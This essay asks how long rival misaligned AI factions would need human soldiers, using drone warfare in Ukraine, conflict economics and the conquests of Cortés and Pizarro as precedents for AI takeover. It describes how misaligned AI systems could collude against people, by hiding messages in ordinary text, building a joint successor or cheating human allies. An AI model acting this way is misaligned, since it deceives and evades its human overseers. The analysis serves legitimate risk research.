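# Drone warfare and how long AI factions would need human soldiers

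## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose that two groups of AI systems, neither of which shares human goals, fight each other for control of the world. Would either group need human soldiers, and for how long? A familiar worry in the study of catastrophic risk from AI is a single system that escapes human control and faces only people. If two groups are fighting each other, governments could demand something in return for joining one side, because their armies might help it win. How much they could demand depends on how much of a soldier's work machines can do. The fullest record of that comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where small drones now cause most of the casualties.

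### Why software would need force

An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act together towards shared goals, in rivalry with other AI systems. It might consist of a thousand copies of one model, or of several models from different companies. A misaligned faction pursues goals that its developers, and people in general, did not intend and would reject. A faction whose goal was to complete an enormous calculation would be misaligned without being malicious, and it would still compete with everyone else for land, electricity and chips.

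An AI faction would want physical force to guard the sites it runs on and to seize or wreck the sites its rival runs on. A program can copy itself to another computer over a network, but every copy has to run somewhere. The largest AI systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. These depend on power stations, transmission lines, cooling equipment and spare parts from factories that may be on another continent. A faction that lost its data centres or what they depend on could not act, however good its software was. An intruder can take over a rival's computers or shut down a power station remotely, but hacking is a poor defence against an explosive drone on a preset course, and it doesn't stop someone inside the building from pulling out the cables.

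Large fixed sites are hard to guard. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainian strikes hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May 2026. Molloy gives two estimates of the refining capacity the campaign put out of action, about a third and nearly 40 per cent. More than 100 air defence systems ring Moscow, but a Ukrainian strike still reached the refinery in the city's Kapotnya district on 18 June. Data centres, like refineries, can't move out of the way. These strikes are evidence about wrecking a site, though, and a faction that wanted its rival's chips intact would have to put something on the ground to take them.

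People's hope of bargaining with AI factions depends on the factions being rivals. An AI system that could already overpower every army on Earth would have little reason to bargain with any of them. Two evenly matched factions might have a reason, because human forces could act as a swing ally, a third party whose choice of side noticeably changes which of two rivals wins. The swing value is a faction's chance of winning with the third party on its side minus its chance with the third party on the other side. People might ask for territory, a share of resources, or a guarantee that the winner will leave them alone. A serious difficulty is that the winning faction might not honour the deal.

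No conflict between AI factions has occurred. In Ukraine, people command both armies for human reasons and use software as one of their tools. The war therefore provides evidence about how far machines fly, what stops them, which jobs they do badly and how many people each one requires, but not about whether AI systems would fight each other or keep a bargain. The record is also lopsided, since all of Molloy's interviewees held Ukrainian or Australian citizenship. Many of the published figures come from Ukrainian ministries and brigades, which are trying to win the war and persuade allies.

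### The machines

A human-crewed force uses weapons that need people in or beside them, such as infantry, tank crews, pilots and ship crews. An uncrewed machine has nobody on board, although people may still steer, launch and repair it. Its operator steers it from a distance. In Ukraine the operator is usually a person, but it could also be software.

The most common of these machines is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that an operator flies using video goggles linked to its camera. Most carry an explosive charge into the target. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), Andriy Meskov, a Ukrainian soldier and drone pilot, described running into a building with two comrades and the drones following them in. He had no time to pick up his rifle. Some operators land the drone by a roadside and wait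 for a vehicle to pass. Soldiers call a drone used this way a sleeping or ambush drone. Russian units also use a larger winged drone, the Molniya, to carry an FPV drone and release it near the target.

Bomber drones are bigger multirotor aircraft that drop their load and fly home. The Ukrainian Vampire belongs to a class of night bombers that, by Molloy's figures, carry up to 15 kilograms up to 40 kilometres. They fly mostly in the dark because a large, slow aircraft is easy to hit with small arms by day. They also lay mines on paths that enemy infantry will probably take, and bring ammunition, food and water to trenches that trucks cannot reach.

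Long-range strike drones resemble cheap cruise missiles. Russia's best-known model is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself under the name Geran. It flies hundreds of kilometres to hit cities and power stations. Ukraine has tested its own drones at ranges of more than 3,000 kilometres. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that the route matters more than the aircraft, and that planners have to study the terrain and the altitude at every critical point before launch. Since late summer 2026 Russia has also sent faster, jet-powered drones against Kyiv. Rannou (2026), in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv*, cites a count by the Ukrainian outlet Texty of more than 630 Russian drones over the city between 1 August and 20 October, twice as many as in the same period of 2025.

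Interceptor drones attack other drones, and their main advantage is price. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor costs about $2,300 and a Shahed drone at least $35,000, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). An air defence missile can cost more than a million dollars. Interceptors have not replaced the older methods. The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv’s air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) describes three soldiers in a field with a heavy machine gun on a truck. One watches through thermal-imaging equipment while another works out how far ahead of the drone to fire, and they may have five seconds to do it.

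A ground robot, or UGV, is an uncrewed land vehicle that armies use for supply, evacuation, mine-laying and attack. One carried Meskov from the front after the explosion shattered his knee. A naval drone is an uncrewed boat, typically low in the water and full of explosives, that an operator steers into a ship or harbour. Ukraine has used them against Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

### Radio links, jamming and the kill zone

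An ordinary FPV drone depends on radio to receive the operator's commands and send back the camera picture. Jamming means broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, strongly enough that the drone no longer receives the commands or the operator no longer sees the picture.

Both armies have spent years trying to get around this. Early drones sent analogue video, which anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch, so soldiers under attack could sometimes see which target the drone was heading for. Digital links that hop between frequencies made the video much harder to intercept. In 2023 most drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 they used frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Jamming that whole range takes many more jammers, and Molloy finds that the front does not have enough.

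A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass thread about as thin as a hair from a spool as it flies. Commands and video travel along the thread instead of by radio, so jammers can't disrupt them. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, documented Russian drones of this kind in March 2024. Ukrainian makers had a version within a week, though one manufacturer told Molloy it had built its first in 2022 but found the cable too expensive. By January 2026 the usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres, and later reports put it at 40 to 50. The thread also lets an operator fly the drone down a stairwell into a basement, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal. One of Molloy's interviewees said that dug-in troops can no longer get the respite they used to have.

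The cable has practical drawbacks. Its spool is heavy and leaves less room for explosives. The cable snags on trees, so the drone has to fly slowly in woodland, and soldiers have started shooting it down with hunting shotguns. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to about $2,500, when a complete radio-controlled FPV drone could cost as little as $350. Both armies import most of their cable from China.

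Engineers have also given some FPV drones software that takes over the last stretch of the flight, so that jamming near the target comes too late. An autonomous machine can carry out a stated task, such as navigating or striking, without a person steering. A radio-controlled FPV drone is uncrewed but not autonomous, because a person steers it for the whole flight. The Hornet, a strike drone with a range of up to 200 kilometres from a company that belongs to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is at least partly autonomous. The Kyiv Independent describes it as able to engage targets "semi-autonomously", but the article does not specify which steps the software takes and which a person takes. This matters because a drone can be autonomous in one task and depend on people for others. A drone that can steer itself into a truck may still need people to carry it to the launch site, choose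 the road it will search and repair it.

Enough of these drones over a front line create a kill zone, the strip on both sides of the front in which drones find and strike most things that move. Reconnaissance drones watch the ground day and night, and within minutes an FPV drone or an artillery shell can reach whatever they spot. Mines cover many of the remaining paths. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes a band about 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides of a front more than 700 miles long. Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian tank commander, told Reuters that armour would no longer enter an open field. His T-72 sits under netting and serves as a fixed gun. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv said that evacuating the wounded took more than three days on average.

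This may not be permanent. Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Reuters that it was too soon to write off tanks and that some new technology might make manoeuvre possible again.

### The war in late 2026

In early December 2026 the war was in its fifth year and the front was close to static. Russia held about 19 per cent of Ukraine. It gained just under 20 square kilometres in November, according to AFP's *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, and had averaged about 10.5 a month since May, against hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group that maps the front, judged on 1 November that Russian forces had lost the initiative across the theatre, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). Russian forces were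 still attacking. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) describes an autumn push towards Dobropillia, a small town in the Donetsk region, that had failed to break through, with both armies ready to commit more reserves. Ukraine's General Staff counted 113 clashes and 8,836 Russian kamikaze drones on 2 December alone, according to UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026), though these figures come from only one side. Diplomacy had also resumed. Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi in November agreed in principle on a large prisoner exchange but left territory unresolved, according to Rouhana's *Russia, Ukraine reach deal on prisoner swap* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky had also said that Ukraine was ready to stop the fighting along the current line, which he called "a very big compromise", according to Yeni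 Şafak's *Zelenskyy Says Ukraine Ready for Ceasefire on Front Line*.

### What the argument needs

Human soldiers would be worth recruiting only if the factions fought each other and used armies to do it. The factions might instead divide the world between them, merge, or never become strong enough to fight. If one faction could shut down the other's computers in an afternoon, or if both relied on weapons that made armies irrelevant, a few hundred thousand infantry would be of little use to either.

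People also have to make the faction they join stronger than it would be with its machines alone. A large army could add little if it only did work the machines already do, while a small group of technicians could add a great deal.

The remaining claim is that machines can replace those people. If so, the offer lasts only until a faction has a machine force, meaning an armed force that fights, supplies itself and repairs itself with little or no human labour. Otherwise, soldiers keep their bargaining power for as long as the rivalry lasts. The fighting in Ukraine gives direct evidence of what people still add and how far machines can replace them. Whether AI systems would go to war with each other at all requires a separate argument.

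## What makes an army worth recruiting

Suppose that factions A and B are at war and a human army could join either. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning with the army on its side and a 45 per cent chance with the army on B's, the army's swing value is 15 percentage points. As long as one of the two factions eventually wins, B has a 55 per cent chance with the army and a 40 per cent chance against it, so the army is worth the same 15 points to B. The army can therefore ask each faction to outbid the other.

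An army's swing value depends on its own strength (its soldiers, weapons and supplies) and on how strong the two factions are. Its swing value can therefore change while the army stays the same. A brigade that could have decided the war one year might make almost no difference a few years later, even with the same soldiers and weapons.

### From strength to a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict usually work with a contest success function, an equation that turns the strengths of two sides into a probability of victory. In the most common version, A wins with probability

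a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a is the strength of A and its allies, b is the strength of B and its allies, and m sets how much an advantage in strength counts. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the equation to study lobbying and similar contests. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, call it the workhorse of the economics of conflict.

Strength in this equation means fighting capacity, which Jia and Skaperdas describe as something an armed force produces from soldiers, technicians, equipment and logistics. They also report a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600, in which better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and better morale by about 27. Military historians scored those qualities knowing who had won, so the scores may favor the victors, although Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that this bias is not severe.

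In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) calls m the "mass effect parameter". When m is 1, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, so a side twice as strong as its enemy wins two times in three. When m is 2, the same side wins four times in five. When m is close to zero, strength hardly matters and the outcome is mostly luck. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, which Hirshleifer identifies with the Lanchester equations, a standard mathematical model of how two forces wear each other down.

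The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't come from any real force. The human army has a strength of 40 throughout, and only the factions and m change.

| Strength of A and B | m | A's chance if the army joins A | A's chance if the army joins B | Swing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 | 58.3% | 41.7% | 16.7 points |
| 100 and 100 | 2 | 66.2% | 33.8% | 32.4 points |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 points |
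| 1,000 and 1,000 | 2 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 3.9 points |
| 150 and 50 | 1 | 79.2% | 62.5% | 16.7 points |
| 150 and 50 | 2 | 93.5% | 73.5% | 20.0 points |

In the second row, one faction has an army that adds 40 to its strength of 100. Squaring both factions' strengths gives 19,600 against 10,000, so the faction with the army wins about 66% of the time (19,600 / 29,600).

When both factions grow tenfold, the army loses almost nine tenths of its swing value, even though its own strength hasn't changed. While the army is small next to two equal factions, its swing value is roughly m times the ratio of its strength to their combined strength, so each doubling of the factions cuts it by about half. To keep its swing value, the army would have to grow as fast as the factions, since an army of 400 shifts the odds between two factions of 1,000 as much as an army of 40 does between two factions of 100.

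### Even and lopsided wars

A third party seems likely to matter most when two rivals are evenly matched. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes research based on this idea. If the rivals are equal, each outside state might change who wins, but a much stronger power can expect to win whatever the minor states do.

In the equation, an army matters more in an even war than in a lopsided one only if m is above 1. At m = 1, the swing value is the army's share of all the strength in the war, so an army of 40 has a swing value of 16.7 points whether the factions stand at 100 and 100 or at 150 and 50. At m = 2, its swing value is 32.4 points in the even war and only 20 in the lopsided one. If the stronger side always won, the army would decide the even war but not the lopsided one, because the weaker faction would have only 90 against 150 even with the army's help.

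The same threshold affects whether anyone would want an ally. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) studied three players competing for one prize and found that two of them ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns. In the equation above, that means m is greater than 1, so two armies have a better chance of winning together than their combined chance if all three sides fought separately. Skaperdas also found that the weaker players tend to ally against the strongest.

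In a lopsided war, the stronger faction would want to recruit the army mainly to keep it from joining the rival. At m = 2, a faction of 150 has a 90 per cent chance of beating a faction of 50 if the army stays out. Recruiting the army raises that only to 93.5 per cent, but the chance falls to 73.5 per cent if the rival recruits it. The stronger faction might therefore pay soldiers simply to stay at home. The weaker faction has more reason to want the soldiers themselves, because they would raise its chances from 10 per cent to 26.5. An army that accepted its offer would still lose about three times in four, which would presumably matter to the soldiers. *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) models a third party that cares who wins and also prefers to be on the winning side.

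### How far to trust the equation

The conclusion that growth erodes swing value depends on using ratios. Hirshleifer proposed a rival version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths:

1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and k has the same role as m. The odds depend on the difference between the two sides, so adding the same amount to both leaves them unchanged. With k at 0.02, one of the values that Hirshleifer plots, an army of 40 has a swing value of 38 points between two factions of 100 or two factions of 1,000. If this version were right, human soldiers would keep their full swing value as the factions grew evenly.

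Hirshleifer thought that ratios suit a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, while differences suit wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who can get tired or distracted. Constant drone surveillance takes away refuges, which if anything favours the ratio version. The difference version also implies that a lead of 1,040 to 1,000 helps as much as a lead of 140 to 100, which is hard to believe. Jia and Skaperdas cite an analysis by Hwang in which ratios fit the data on seventeenth-century European wars better than differences did, but they stress how little empirical work exists. Nobody has measured m for a war between machine forces, so the example can show which way swing value moves but cannot provide a forecast.

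Two simplifications are easier to fix. Jia and Skaperdas give a version that multiplies each side's strength by a constant, which can represent a defender's advantage, and others that allow for a draw. A static front like Ukraine's is closer to a draw than to a victory for either side, and an army that could do no more than break a stalemate would still have something to offer.

### Delivery, substitutes and timing

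The example assumes that all 40 units go where their leaders promised, but real armies split. If 25 units join A as agreed and the other 15 join B, A's chance of winning at m = 2 is 54 per cent instead of 66. A government that wants to sell its army's support must be able to deliver the whole army, and a faction that doubts it can will offer less.

A faction also has no reason to pay more for an army than the same help would cost elsewhere. If A can build 40 units of machines for less than the army's price, it can match B even if the army joins B. The army is in a better position if it does something the machines do badly. The equation leaves this out because it adds the army's strength to the faction's, as though the two were interchangeable.

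Earlier work had shown that three players competing for a prize they cannot divide never form an alliance if the allies' efforts are perfect substitutes. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) examines efforts that are not perfect substitutes. In its model the winning allies still have to fight each other for the prize, but alliances do form when their efforts are moderately complementary, meaning that each makes the other's more effective. Efforts that are too complementary also prevent a meaningful alliance. Soldiers would thus do better to complement a faction's machines than to add to their number.

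An army also has to arrive before the war ends, so one that needs a year to mobilise has no swing value in a six-month war. Waiting can still raise an army's swing value if the factions wear each other down. If both fell from 100 to 50, the swing value of the army of 40 at m = 2 would rise from 32 points to 53. The risk is that one faction wins while the army waits.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

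The idea that a small, capable newcomer might win by gathering local allies has already appeared in writing about AI. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued from three sixteenth-century conquests that an AI system might take over without overwhelming technology. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian, but reports that he later read three long histories and kept his conclusions. In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process", in which each victory brings the conqueror more allies for the next battle.

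Kokotajlo's best example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove him out with heavy losses, and he took shelter in Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the empire for decades. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked the capital again in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs.

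In the discussion after his talk, Kokotajlo put Cortés's army at 98 per cent native allies, though Kokotajlo's own troop numbers imply 98.8 to 99.5 per cent. Matthew Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts the Spaniards at less than 1 per cent of the attackers, which supports the higher range. A thousand Spaniards alone could not have besieged a city of more than 200,000 people, so the allies' swing value in 1521 must have been very large. The allies had also come in time, when Cortés had just lost much of his force. Smallpox also weakened the city's defence, though it was killing people on all sides.

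Historians disagree with Kokotajlo about whose war it was. Restall calls the siege a Mexican tragedy rather than a Spanish military action. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the empire. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, sums up his account as "in many respects a civil war between natives". Restall has since gone further. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's review, he rejects the assumption that Cortés led the conquest at all. On this reading, the Tlaxcalans were fighting an old enemy and recruited the Spaniards as a swing ally.

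In a related objection, one reader of Kokotajlo's talk said that the locals had always been mutually hostile peoples, each looking for help against the others, rather than a single mass that a conqueror could absorb. Another reader concluded that an invader can find support early in a war, but that conquering one region does not necessarily help with the next. Kokotajlo replied that empires would never have grown if holding territory usually cost more than it brought in. The first objection also affects what soldiers could charge, because human governments are divided too. A faction that needed one army could negotiate with several, or offer one country help against its neighbour, and competition between the governments would drive down the price.

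The allies at Tenochtitlan did not reliably act as a bloc either. Restall describes a battle at the end of June 1521 in which the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, about a tenth of the company. Tens of thousands of the native attackers then went home, and came back in July when the defenders were retreating. Anyone recruiting an army could reasonably value such support less, because it is least dependable when it is most needed.

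Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca empire fits the theory less well. He entered the empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months. Pizarro allied with Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, only after he had killed the emperor. Local allies mattered a good deal to the later conquest, but Pizarro made it possible by capturing the emperor without their help. A faction that could capture the people or computers at the centre of a rival's command might likewise have little need for a large army at first.

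Afonso de Albuquerque fought for Portugal around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did, and neither plague nor civil war explains his success. Kokotajlo considers local allies crucial to him as well. But Afonso wanted strategic ports, which he could take and hold without controlling the country behind them. He also had more reinforcements from home than Cortés or Pizarro. An outsider with a narrow aim needs less help, which would matter if an AI faction wanted only a few of a country's power stations and chip factories.

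People would benefit most from a case in which locals could decide a contest between rival outsiders, but none of these cases quite matches that. Locals did have opportunities, since the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, and Pizarro fought other Spaniards during the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler allied with one group of Europeans against another and came out on top. He suspects this was partly because the Europeans were skilled strategists and stayed united when it mattered. Cortés surprised the force sent to arrest him and took the survivors into his own army, which ended the quarrel before anyone in Mexico could exploit it. Rivals may also make a deal with each other at the third party's expense.

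### What the Tlaxcalans received

Tlaxcala gave the Spanish tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country and its ways of fighting, food, and refuge, according to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Carballo also explains why the allies expected a better outcome than they got. A dominant city in central Mexico taxed the places it defeated and otherwise mostly left them to run themselves. Tlaxcala's leaders had good reason to think that a new power would do the same, but Spain was beginning to rule directly.

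The victory did not immediately give the Spaniards control of Mexico. Restall describes Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, as poised to take over regional power in August 1521. Fighting in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years, and most soldiers on the Spanish side were still native. But the allies had helped destroy the only rival they could have threatened to join, so their armies, though still large, no longer had swing value between Spain and the Aztecs. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

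The Tlaxcalans did get some reward for their service, but they had to keep arguing for it. For the rest of the sixteenth century they pressed their claim to partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic", while continuing to fight in Spain's wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a collection of royal concessions, dated 1732 to 1808, as part of a centuries-long campaign in which Tlaxcalans reminded the Crown of their loyalty and service.

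The evidence from that campaign is also hard to interpret. Spanish accounts of service deliberately understated the native forces, according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, and the Tlaxcalans answered with their own version, in which they rescued Cortés during the siege. Carballo notes that a Tlaxcalan history prepared for the Spanish king shows locals greeting Cortés with turkeys and omits the battles they first fought against him.

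The privileges probably helped Tlaxcala less than their written terms suggest. *Significación de Tlaxcala*, an article in *Historia Mexicana*, argues that historians have exaggerated their social importance. Like its neighbours, Tlaxcala supplied labour for works in the Atlixco valley and for Puebla cathedral, and it suffered epidemics as everywhere else did.

The Tlaxcalans may have chosen reasonably, since they had an enemy next door and no way of knowing what Spain would become. Groups may also ally when they foresee betrayal. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) model three agents sharing power in an authoritarian state and find that two can combine against the third even when both expect to turn on each other after winning. People could likewise join an AI faction knowing that the agreement might not outlast the war, if they thought the other faction would treat them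 worse.

### Soldiers whom Cortés could not build

The comparison fails on the supply of new soldiers. Cortés landed with 500 men and had about 1,000 two years later, mostly because other Spaniards arrived by ship and joined him. He could win over more allies in Mexico, but he could not produce more Spaniards there. While the war lasted, he could not replace the Tlaxcalans with anything easier to obtain. Even afterwards, Spain governed through local elites and relied on tribute and labour from native communities, so the conquered population remained of some value to it.

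An AI faction with factories could make more of its own soldiers. If Cortés had been able to double his 1,000 men repeatedly using Mexican wood and metal, he would have had 128,000 after seven doublings, more than the lower estimate of his allies' numbers. Tlaxcala would then have had much less to bargain with, even with the same number of warriors. How fast a faction could double its army even once depends on its factories and on who works in them.

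## Whether rival AI systems would fight, and fight with armies

How fast a faction can build an army matters little if it can settle with its rival or win without one.

### Settling over human heads

AI systems that do not share human goals probably do not share each other's either, so it seems possible to play them off against one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, accepts that such systems would have no loyalty to each other but argues that they would still combine against people. They could communicate faster and more precisely with each other than with people, so they could exchange many offers while a human government was still preparing one. Each round gives the negotiators another chance to protect their interests at the expense of anyone absent. The essay compares them to oligarchs who fear and hate each other but still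 exploit a country together.

Its main illustration is a story about a pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations both want to colonise. The nations are old enemies who hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe knows where the resources are and offers to lead one nation's men into a trap if the other promises protection and a share of the proceeds. The tribe member is asking for little, and the nation that receives the offer seriously considers it.

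But before its next meeting with the tribe, that nation meets its enemy several times to argue over how to divide the territory. At one meeting its envoys hint that the locals dislike the other side. The hint wins them a point, but it also makes the enemy more suspicious, so the trap is less likely to work and the tribe's offer is worth less. After a few more exchanges both nations know about the scheme. The enemy then makes a counter-offer that the tribe could not have matched, and the two nations cheat the tribe together.

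The essay also describes more exotic ways for AI systems to reach a deal, which it considers plausible but unnecessary. The systems might hide messages in ordinary text without people being able to detect them. Very capable systems might come to reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would agree to without communicating. They might also build a joint successor, a new AI system whose goals were a weighted mixture of theirs, and hand it all their resources. People could not safely join them in this because they could not check the successor's goals. The essay concedes that building the successor might be difficult, since each system would have a motive to tamper with it in its own favour.

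### Coalitions that include people

A reader commenting on the essay disputed its history, arguing that colonial powers did fight each other and that local peoples took sides. The essayist asked how often the colonised were better off for it. The reader did not claim that they usually were, but thought that outcomes had varied a great deal and that the choice of ally had probably mattered, citing the Cherokee as having fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Neither offered much evidence. Both could be partly right, since colonial powers could fight each other for generations and still exclude their local allies from the peace settlement.

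The same reader also thought it unlikely that every AI system would be completely misaligned. Systems that were partly aligned with people would naturally form a coalition with them, and the rest might form a counter-coalition out of necessity, much as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. People could then side with a faction that cared about them to some degree, instead of choosing between two that were indifferent. Even slight concern could make that faction's promise easier to believe, since it would lose little by keeping it.

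The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects AI systems to have conflicts among themselves, as people do, with humans divided between the sides. He doubts that future wars will mostly set AI against humanity. He argues that wars come less from differing goals than from the breakdown of institutions that normally keep the peace, so AI systems with very different goals could live together under law. If he is right, humans would be involved in most conflicts between AI systems but would rarely bargain as a single bloc.

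Laws might give people an advantage that the tribe in the story didn't have. Governments have enforced contracts for centuries for their own reasons, and an AI system might trust a contract with a government more than a promise from a rival that routinely broke the law. But a faction that wanted most of the world's resources would probably want more than a government would agree to give it.

### Why a deal might not hold

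Political scientists have long asked why states fight when both would save lives and money by agreeing on the likely result. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies one standard answer, the bargaining model of war, to a conflict between AI systems and people. In the model, two sides dispute a stock of resources that a war would partly destroy. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the stock, each can expect to gain, on average, 40 per cent of the original stock by fighting. Both would therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

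The model also shows how human help could lead to a treaty. In the earlier example, an army of 40 joined one of two factions of 100 and raised its chance of winning to 66 per cent when m was 2. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, fighting is then worth about 53 per cent of the total to that faction and 27 per cent to its rival. The rival would do better to give up any share below 73 per cent than to fight. The army's ally could use this swing value to get a better treaty, and would then no longer need the army. People would have helped without a battle, like the tribe whose offer was used in someone else's negotiation, and they would have to hope that the faction still paid them.

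Goldstein argues that bargaining between AI and people could break down in three ways. The first is disagreement about who would win. If each side put its own chances at 70 per cent, each would value war at 56 per cent of the resources, and no split could give both of them that much. Goldstein points out that test scores do not translate into chances of victory, that AI systems are hard to interpret, and that there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Two AI factions might analyse the evidence more alike than an AI system and a general would, but they would also lack a precedent, and each would have a reason to bluff.

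Power shifts look harder to solve, because they can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose that the disputed resources yield one unit a year for ten years, that a war would destroy a fifth of this output, and that factions A and B are evenly matched today. Fighting now would give B 4 units on average. If B waits a year, A's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent, and A could then offer B only what B would expect to get by fighting, about 0.72 units over the remaining nine years. Even if A gave B all of the first year's output, B would get only 1.72 units in total. An even split for the full ten years would give each faction 5 units, but B attacks because it has no reason to believe that A would honour the split once A was stronger.

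Goldstein expects such shifts in power as AI systems gain computing power and data, as abilities appear suddenly in larger systems, and as AI systems improve other AI systems. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because rational rivals may be able to keep renegotiating while power changes gradually. Goldstein wrote about AI and people, but the argument seems to apply at least as well to two AI factions, either of which might make a breakthrough first. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, lists power shifts among the things that could push AI agents into conflict with each other and with people.

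The assets the factions would be dividing could make this worse. Goldstein cites the Golan Heights, high ground that would give whoever held it a military advantage, so any bargain over it also affected each side's future strength. Data centres and chip factories are similar. A faction that gave up a tenth of its chips in exchange for peace would be weaker in the next negotiation, when its rival could ask for another tenth.

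The stronger faction might try to prove that it would not abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem for states competing to build powerful AI. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only that state knows whether it would use that advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. If it cannot convince the other state of its restraint, the other may attack first. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests that human support might also lead an AI faction to strike earlier, since each faction weighs the benefit of growing stronger against the risk that a rival strikes first.

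### Limits that both sides can recognise

Goldstein's remaining cause is a lack of focal points, which affects how far a war spreads once it starts. A focal point is a stopping place that both sides recognise without discussing it, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

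People and AI systems could find it hard to expect restraint from each other. Armies spare enemy cities partly because they have cities of their own, but an AI system may have no civilians to protect, and biological weapons may not affect it at all. Two AI factions would have much more in common, since both would depend on data centres and power stations. Each could spare the other's and expect the same in return. This cause of escalation therefore looks weaker between AI factions than between AI and people. That is limited comfort for people, because a rule that protected data centres would not necessarily protect the towns around them.

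### Promises written in code

AI systems might be able to trust each other in a way that governments can't, by reading each other's programs. The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. More flexible programs reason about what an opponent will do, so they can cooperate without being copies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes DupocBot, which betrays its opponent unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate. When two DupocBots meet, both cooperate, and neither player could do better by switching to another program. However, mutual betrayal is also a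 stable outcome of the wider game of choosing programs, so the mathematics shows that a deal is possible but doesn't show that the players would reach one.

Practical results have been less encouraging. In a tournament that Fallenstein reported in 2013, programs received their opponents' code before playing. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing that code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work in which the ability to simulate an opponent made the players worse off by allowing new threats. A warring faction would also have to know that its rival was running the code it had shared. Checking could mean putting inspectors or sensors inside the rival's data centres, and these might also reveal how to attack the centres.

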